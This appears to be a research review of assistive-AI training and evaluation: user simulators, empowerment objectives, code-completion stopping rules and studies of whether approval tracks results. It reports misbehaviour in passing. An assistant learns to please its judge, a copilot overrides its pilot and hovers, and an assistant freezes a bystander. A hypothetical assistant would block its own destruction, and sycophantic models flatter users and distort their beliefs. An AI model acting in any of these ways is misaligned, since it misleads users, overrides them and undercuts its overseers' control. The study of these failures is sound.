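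Mistakes in the game are easy to see and undo. Placing a wrong block loses one point, but breaking it on the next step earns back 0.95, so the assistant risks little by guessing boldly. A wrongly deleted file or a mistaken email can do far more harm, and the person may not notice for days.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way.

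| Part of the game | In Minecraft | Proposed for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moving, placing and breaking blocks | Chat messages |
| Hidden goal | The plan of the house | A written description of a task |
| Simulated user | A model that imitates and plans | A language model playing someone with that task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | Correct minus incorrect changes | Another language model's judgment of whether the assistant completed the task |

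They expect two benefits over RLHF. Since the assistant earns its reward over a whole conversation, it has a reason to ask questions when the task is unclear. It also has less reason to deceive the user, because the judge knows the real task and would give a low score to work that only looked finished. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so the assistant would have an incentive to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

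Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the closest trial of this proposal so far in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained a small language model in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's intent, but the assistant did not. Only the simulated user differed between versions. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots.

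They then had 283 people work on a piece of writing and choose between two assistants' replies at every turn. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of real conversations with a checklist for judging each reply.

| Comparison | Wins with people | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against no such training | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against no such training | 58.1% | 68.4% |
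| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the role-playing user | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training with the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people. This matches the Minecraft result that models of the user work better when based on recordings of real behavior. Using a larger model for the simulated user helped significantly when it was fine-tuned but not when it was role-playing. The WildBench figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of the fine-tuned user, because it was trained on different conversations from the same collection of chats as the test.

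The trial also exposes a weakness in the argument about deception. A judge who knows the task may remove the incentive to deceive the user, but the assistant can still learn to write what the judge scores highly. Training raised the judges' average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the role-playing user, and from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, which this assistant had not encountered in training. Yet people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Since they chose between individual replies, the study measured which assistant they preferred, not the quality of the finished writing.

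Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured whether assistants discover the hidden task. A simulated user begins with a vague request, such as needing something to keep a child busy. The assistant can ask questions before ranking 15 possible tasks. On average, fourteen models running with little or no extended reasoning ranked the correct task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

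With more specific shopping requests, people acting as the assistant succeeded 48% of the time, and the best model 37%. When the models read conversations people had conducted, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so they could infer the task from good answers but were poor at getting those answers. Reinforcement learning raised one small model's success with vague shopping requests only from 15% to 24%, but it cut how often the model was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%. So the model mainly improved at recognizing when it was uncertain, which an assistant must do to defer at the right times.

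Other researchers are changing the reward or the simulated user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant that takes the penalty for each of its options as input, so a designer can make it ask questions more or less often. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users that assess each reply in the first person.

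None of these methods searches through possible futures as AssistanceZero does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that existing solvers for assistance games can't handle goals and actions expressed in language, so they have a language model do a little planning during the conversation, without any training. Their system predicts how the user would answer a question under each possible intent, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and subtracts the user's effort. It asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked only about one-fifth as many questions.

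When the simulated user could correct the system afterwards, asking often had no advantage. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure what a request means, success is worth 1, and each question the user answers or mistake they correct subtracts 0.1. Asking first is then worth 0.9, while acting first is worth 0.96 because the user has to make a correction only 40% of the time. If a wrong action also did lasting damage that subtracted another 0.2, acting first would be worth 0.88, and the assistant should ask.

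## Completing only what is predictable: empowerment and the code-completion study

AssistanceZero helps by working out which house the person wants. An assistant can also help without inferring a goal, by making it easier for people to do whatever they choose. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, but it would have to know where they are going. If it clears the hallway instead, it only has to know that the objects are in the way.

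### Measuring what a person can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a measure of this kind of help in 2005, called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information a person's actions can carry about the future:

empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is a sequence of actions the person might take, and S is the state they end up in. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the final state when they don't know what the person will do, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once they know. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, whether or not they do it.

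When actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach. In the cup scene, an arm that always goes to the cup the person pushes toward gives them one bit. If it goes to the other cup 10% of the time, they have 0.53 bits. If it always fetches the water, they have zero bits, even if they want water.

Adding options doesn't always increase empowerment. In one example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

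### Boxed in by blocks

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a simulated grid. A person in the simulation walked straight toward a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The person was hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move, on four sides at the center of the grid or on two sides in a corner, but the assistant could slide the blocks into neighboring spaces. One assistant inferred the goal from the person's moves. The other simulated 1,000 possible futures and favored moves that led to a larger number of different end states.

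| Assistant | Center: success | Center: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.6 | 100% | 4.4 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.5 |
| Infers it with every space as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 | 90% | 4.4 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.2 |

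Goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, it often failed when the goal was at the center, because the assistant moved a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so they stayed stuck until time ran out after 1,000 steps. An assistant that increases empowerment would move the block simply because it was in the person's way.

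The step counts leave out failed trials, so they make goal inference look better than it was. With every space as a candidate goal and the person at the center, including the failures would raise the average to about 500 steps. But the simulated person could communicate only by walking, and a real person would presumably have complained about the block.

Du and colleagues also added a reward for empowerment to the lander copilot of Reddy and colleagues, which changes a pilot's input only when it is bad enough. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they used the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random flights. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. The new copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer anywhere. But when the reward for empowerment was too large, the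 copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft that has landed has few possible futures left, so an assistant rewarded only for preserving the pilot's options can earn more by keeping the craft in the air.

### From possible actions to usual ones

Many goals leave people with fewer options in this way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. Nobody would want an assistant to interfere with that decision.

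Their own measure, effective empowerment, stays closer to what people do. It drops the maximum and measures how much information a person's actual choices carry about the future, given how that person usually behaves. A door that they never use therefore adds nothing. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum reward on average:

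√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

β is again the reliability of a noisily rational person. The proof assumes that the measure looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is a poor fit for programming, where nearly all possible strings of characters are useless. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so an assistant can meet it and still obstruct a particular goal, such as landing.

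Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people. On grids with five or more blocks, it did better than Du's method, which did worse than moving blocks at random. In Overcooked, a cooking video game, their assistant and its simulated partner scored 91 in a cramped kitchen. The pair scored 39 when the assistant inferred the partner's reward and 69 when it acted at random.

In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have finished a dish sooner, but the assistant used the same pot as its partner because that gave the partner's choice more effect.

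### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

Several of the same researchers then studied code completion. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to stop before that part. They reason that text anyone could predict reveals little about where a program is going, so programmers give up little influence by letting the assistant type it.

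Their method, Empower, uses a language model as a judge. Given the beginning of a program that already exists, the judge estimates how probable the actual next tokens were (a token is a word or part of one). The rule keeps the longest run of tokens for which

−log₂ P(run | program so far) < η

The left-hand side is the judge's total surprise in bits, and η is a threshold. The rule is the same as requiring the product of the token probabilities to stay above 2 to the power −η. Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in`, and the rest of the program continues like this:

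| Next token | Probability | Running product | Total surprise (bits) | η = 0.32 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 | Kept | Kept |
| `(` | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 | Kept | Kept |
| `len(` | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 | Kept | Kept |
| `scores` | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.58 | Stop | Kept |
| `)):` | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.62 | – | Kept |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.36 | – | Kept |
| `scores` | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4.36 | – | Stop |

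At a threshold of 0.32, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the rule stops after the third token and the programmer chooses the list. At a threshold of 4, the product can fall to about 0.06, so the suggestion also includes a list and the start of the code that uses it. Because surprise adds up, even very predictable text eventually reaches the limit. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the rule would keep four tokens at the lower threshold and 54 at the higher one.

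To prepare the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut each program at a random point and use the rule to select the text that follows. They then train the assistant to write that text and stop. Nobody has to rate suggestions or say what the program is for.

An inequality connects the method to empowerment. A token can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the token itself, so a predictable token can't have much influence. But an unpredictable token doesn't always have much influence either. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The assistant learns to stop there anyway, so the programmer does some extra typing but loses no control.

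A more serious gap between the theory and the rule is that entropy averages over everything the programmer might write next, while the rule uses only the token the programmer did write. Suppose the judge gives `<` a probability of 0.9 and `<=` a probability of 0.1. The choice has 0.47 bits of entropy and may determine whether the program works. But if the programmer wrote `<`, the surprisal of that token is only 0.15 bits, so even the strict threshold can let the assistant make the choice.

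Empower needs no list of goals, but the judge's predictions still depend on what programmers usually want. For example, a programmer may want a list sorted in ascending or descending order. Both goals need `scores.sort(` and differ at the next token. If they are equally likely, no next token is probable enough, so the rule stops there, having taken the step common to both goals, much as hindsight optimization does. If the program so far makes ascending order 95% likely, the rule continues, and one programmer in twenty gets the wrong order. Hindsight optimization would also weigh how serious that mistake is, whereas Empower uses the same threshold for a line that prints a message and a line that deletes a file.

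### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model playing the programmer. On each of 554 competition problems, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. In the next table, every assistant is a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B plays the programmer.

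| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Empower (η = 0.32) | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Untrained, any length | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 53.7% | 15.6% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 25.7% | 10.4% |

The untrained assistant that made short suggestions had by far the highest acceptance rate, but the programmer solved only about half as many problems with it as with Empower. A short suggestion can be harmless enough to accept but still not bring the program closer to a solution. Two other assistant models showed the same pattern, though for one of them the difference in problems solved was too small to be sure of.

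Ellis and colleagues therefore propose a score that counts both success and effort. An unsolved problem scores 0, and a solved one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 would score 0.82, while one who writes all 600 tokens of the program without help would score 0.74. Empower had the highest score in every comparison, but the researchers guessed the weights for reading and writing.

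None of the comparisons includes the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not whether any of them helped. The test also favored methods that learn from the programmer's own text. The same model wrote the programs used for training and played the programmer, so the assistant had learned what was predictable for the same simulated user it was tested with.

### Eighteen real programmers

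Eighteen people then tried two assistants in a code editor. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player walking on a grid with lava. They spent up to 25 minutes on it without help, then up to 15 minutes on it with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower (η = 4) | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
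| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The 78% preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not.

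These figures suggest that people mainly appreciated being interrupted less. They accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 per person compared with 21, but the number they did not accept was much lower, about 191 compared with 312. The deletion figures are less favorable to Empower than they look, because its suggestions were about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant.

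Comparing Empower with an assistant that offered equally few and equally short suggestions, but stopped at arbitrary places, would have shown whether the stopping point matters. In the simulation, an assistant trained on random lengths did much worse than Empower, but Ellis and colleagues didn't test one with people.

They chose the threshold of 4 after a pilot study, which makes the result harder to interpret. They say their assistant completes only what is obvious, but at this threshold the training text could include several real choices, as in the loop above. The version in the simulation came closest to completing only the obvious. So the human study is weaker evidence that people want an assistant to stop at the first decision than that they like it to stop sooner than usual.

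The study also doesn't show that people wrote better programs. Participants could run tests on their code, but Ellis and colleagues don't report how many programs passed or how long people took, which productivity trials of coding tools try to measure. Participants had also spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they used an assistant, and probably knew roughly what they wanted to write. An assistant that finishes predictable lines is most useful at that point. Someone who was stuck might have preferred a longer suggestion, even a partly wrong one.

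A preference formed in 15 minutes is also a short-term measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimizing for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long run. It uses "empowerment" in the everyday sense, and the Empower study does not test for this effect.

### Predictable mistakes

Empower supplies the programmer's predicted next action, but only when the prediction is confident. Copying the builder's next action was of little use in Minecraft, but it makes more sense in a code editor, where the programmer is waiting at the cursor. Confidently predicted code can still be wrong. If a programmer has made the same off-by-one mistake in two loops, a good model will predict it in the third.

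In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's uncertainty shows programmers where its code needs attention. They gave 30 programmers flawed completions from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Some completions had no highlighting. In others, the editor highlighted either the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability or the tokens an earlier group of programmers had changed most often.

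Highlighting the tokens that other people had changed made participants faster and their edits better targeted, while highlighting the improbable tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. In one completion, the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1, but the improbable token was the function's name, which was fine. Many names would have done equally well, so each had a low probability. An assistant that followed Codex's probabilities would have left the function name to the programmer and might have typed the wrong number itself.

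The highlights based on edits had an unrealistic advantage, because the earlier group had corrected the same completions. Newer models also make fewer mistakes than Codex did. But the distinction between improbable text and text that needs changing doesn't depend on the model's quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose using the usage logs of coding tools to learn which tokens programmers tend to correct. An assistant could also stop at those tokens and leave them to the user, even when they are highly probable.

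*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's surprise at pieces of code with recordings of programmers' brain activity as they read the same code. The model's surprise peaked where people were confused, and higher peaks went with stronger signs of confusion. This is some evidence that a model's surprise resembles a person's, so a language model may be a reasonable guide to what a typical programmer expects to read.

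That isn't the same as knowing what a particular programmer wants to write. A line such as `int R = 3 + V1++;` is confusing because it does two things at once, even if the programmer had no important decision to make there. A loop that is boilerplate to an expert may be the part a student is trying to learn. The summary of the conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2026) describes the training text as text the assistant "is confident every human would write". In the experiments, though, a language model had written the programs, and a small model that hadn't seen the problems estimated how predictable the programs were.

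### Other people's options, and options nobody can use

Giving one person more options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes for the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions influenced the future less than they would have with an assistant acting at random.

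| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment, empowerment assistant | Layouts with disempowerment, goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both assistants often harmed the bystander, but the goal-inferring one caused harm far more often when it was powerful. It repeatedly froze the bystander near the user, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculations allowed for a bystander who moved at random. When the researchers rewarded the assistant for both people's empowerment, the bystander often had more influence, but the user reached fewer goals.

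Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to the measure itself. Standard empowerment says nothing about whether people can reach the goals they might have, and it ignores human error. An assistant that maximized it would offer as many options as possible, and would see no reason to ask for confirmation, because it assumes that people never give an order by mistake. They propose measuring a person's power as

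power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of C(g)²]

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted it, given how people really behave, with a discount for delay. If someone can reliably get either of two drinks, the sum of the squared probabilities is 2 and they have one bit of power. If they can try for any of four drinks but succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so they have zero bits. Squaring the probabilities makes two reliable options worth more than four unreliable ones.

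Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant using this measure would limit how many options it offers. For a noisily rational person, the best number is about e^β − 1, or six if β is 2. In another of their examples, people give or confirm the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, so the assistant would ask for confirmation once before acting. These results come from small mathematical examples, with no test on people.

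The new measure has its own problems. The assistant would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because it would count the permanent loss of its help as a loss of human power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground between empowerment and assistance games, in which the assistant weights each possible goal by how likely it currently thinks the person is to have it. After three pushes toward cup A, such an assistant would mostly make A easier to reach but still give some weight to keeping B within reach. Du and colleagues had suggested something similar after their grid experiment. They proposed that when an assistant that infers goals has put a block on the wrong space and the person is standing beside the block, the assistant could switch to empowerment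 and move the block away.

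## Do approval and results come apart with language-model assistants?

Other studies went further than the Empower study by measuring both what people thought of a language-model assistant and whether it helped them. Several found that people liked help that didn't work, whereas robot users had often disliked help that did. The language-model pattern is far from universal, and it may already be out of date for programming tools.

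### Nineteen percent slower, and convinced of the opposite

The best-known case is a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 16 programmers to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running the Claude models of early 2025.

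Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not AI was allowed. But they misjudged how the assistant affected their speed. That mistake mattered because AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, so a programmer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it.

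Programmers lost the time on many small tasks. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's generations, and often reviewed, tested or edited the code before rejecting it. Three quarters said they read every line it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labeled, programmers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

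After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was entirely because the programmers mistakenly believed it made them faster, and some participants said that working with AI took less effort. If people accept slower work because it is easier, their approval isn't an error, just as it isn't an error to enjoy steering a robot arm. But a preference for easier work can't explain why the programmers thought they had been faster.

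The trial was small, and its setting put the assistant at a disadvantage. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers already knew how to do, and several complained that the assistant lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. It isn't clear that practice would have helped. Only one participant was first recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that person was faster with AI. A second participant later reported over 100 hours, and the estimated gain for the two was roughly zero.

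### When people won't work without it

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
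| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, though both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because programmers' fondness for AI now affects who takes part and which tasks they submit. Some programmers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One who had been in the first trial was torn about returning and explained, "I really like using AI!" Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

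Withholding tasks from the study can hide a real benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, saving 25% overall. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people from taking part, so their refusal to work without AI didn't only reflect how much they valued it.

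People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have meanwhile become very large. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people using AI are tempted to do extra tasks that are quick but unimportant, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

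METR has some reasons to think these figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public results for two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied, so the sample probably leans toward those with strong opinions.

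The tools have kept improving since then. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people optimizing a program with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. That comparison has no group working without AI, so it can't show whether users now judge the benefit correctly. The first trial is good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether an assistant helps or hinders them, but we can't infer much from it about what current assistants do.

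### What an accepted suggestion is worth

Companies that sell code-completion tools can't run a randomized trial on every update, but they can easily count how often people accept a suggestion. To see what that count leaves out, consider the time a suggestion saves on average:

net time saved = acceptance rate × time saved when accepted − time spent reading

Suppose one assistant offers short completions that take 1 second to read and save 4 seconds when accepted, and programmers accept 30% of them. After subtracting reading time, each suggestion saves 0.2 seconds on average. Another assistant offers longer completions that take 4 seconds to read and save a minute when accepted, but programmers accept only 10% of them. Its suggestions save an average of 2 seconds each, ten times as much at a third of the acceptance rate. Time spent repairing accepted code would reduce these savings.

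*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people accepted AI suggestions with how well they performed, using models that are long obsolete. The study gave 243 people, mostly computer-science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding problems as they could. Some worked without AI, some had autocomplete and others had a chat window. The models received the problem descriptions only if participants typed them in, so the task was hidden from the assistant, as it is in an assistance game.

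People without AI took 400 seconds per problem on average. The next table shows how this time changed with the three models that Mozannar and colleagues tested as both autocomplete and chat. The times combine both forms, while the acceptance rates are for autocomplete alone.

| Model | Change in time per problem | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% |
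| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |

CodeLlama-34b appeared to save people over a minute per problem, but they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it the least helpful of the three. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that acceptance rates reflect how helpful people think a model is, but not necessarily how well they perform with it.

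The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, so the mismatch depends on the order of the other two models. The difference between their acceptance rates could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time saved with CodeLlama-34b compared with no AI (p = 0.12). No model significantly increased the number of problems people solved. The mismatch is clearer between chat and autocomplete, since participants rated chat significantly more helpful but performed about equally well with either.

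Mozannar and colleagues also measured whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. By this measure, CodeLlama-34b moved ahead of CodeLlama-7b, which matches the task times. A developer of coding tools could collect the same data almost as easily as acceptance rates.

### More code, but not as much more software

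Larger studies of professional programmers mostly find that AI increases their output. In the earliest of these, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received a code-completion assistant. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and also gained more from it. The developers who chose to use it therefore tended to be those it helped, which suggests that approval and results can agree.

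*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Ten months later, the number merged per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44. Other things had also changed at the company, and the main estimate is that AI itself raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

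After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The programmers in METR's first trial worked on projects that averaged about ten years old, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

He and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction, and because the company had ordered the increase, the developers' heavy use of AI doesn't show that they liked it. The study did record reviewers' approval. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. If reviewers approve more changes while examining fewer of them closely, their approval is weaker evidence that the code is good. The share of changes that developers later reversed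 didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses undiscovered defects.

Code that passes review may not become software that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The number of saved code changes rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% once autonomous agents were added too. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

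They attribute this to the parts of the job that still need people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity that low means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI's part grows to 2.8 times its original size and the human part stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by at most 26%. A programmer in this position could truthfully report that coding was almost three times as fast and still be badly wrong about how much more software they were finishing.

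Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Scientists may face a comparable problem. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers who received free access to the company's coding agent had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group after six months, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so an increase may still come. Researchers who had already chosen to use such agents produced more than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

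### Advice that takes the user's side

A programmer can run an assistant's code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for advice about an argument with their sister has no such test and may judge the answer largely by how it makes them feel. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic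 one. Yet they rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The paper published in *Science* in 2026 reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people.

These experiments compare approval with results more directly than most because they randomly assigned people to models. But the results they measured were intentions, recorded soon after the conversation. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologized or whether an apology would have been right. Some people in a real conflict have done nothing wrong, so a model that agreed with them would be correct and would deserve its higher rating. The finding that agreement makes people more certain is therefore better supported than any claim that it left each of them worse off.

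*Who's in Charge?* looked for similar effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had an AI system classify each conversation by its potential to disempower the user, which they define as a risk of distorting the person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, the assistant might confirm that strangers are persecuting the user, call a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

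Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This is only a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, and a lonely or distressed person may be both more at risk and more grateful for any reply. They also found that ratings fell below the usual level when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on the assistant's words or judgments, and in some cases regretted it. However, users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave favorable ratings.

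### Disliking what works and liking what doesn't

Javdani's grasping participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization but still leaned toward blending. Their beliefs about the help were accurate, and they weighed speed against control differently from the experimenters, so showing them their times would have told them nothing new. METR's programmers were mistaken about how fast they were, and seeing their times might have changed their minds. The sycophancy participants mostly lacked the other person's side of the story, which the assistant didn't have either.

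The difference in direction is therefore partly due to what people could perceive. When a robot arm pulls against the hand, the user notices the drawback immediately, even if the arm is saving time. When an assistant writes forty lines in a few seconds, the user sees the benefit first, and the extra work comes later, a bit at a time, as a bug to fix or a colleague's review.

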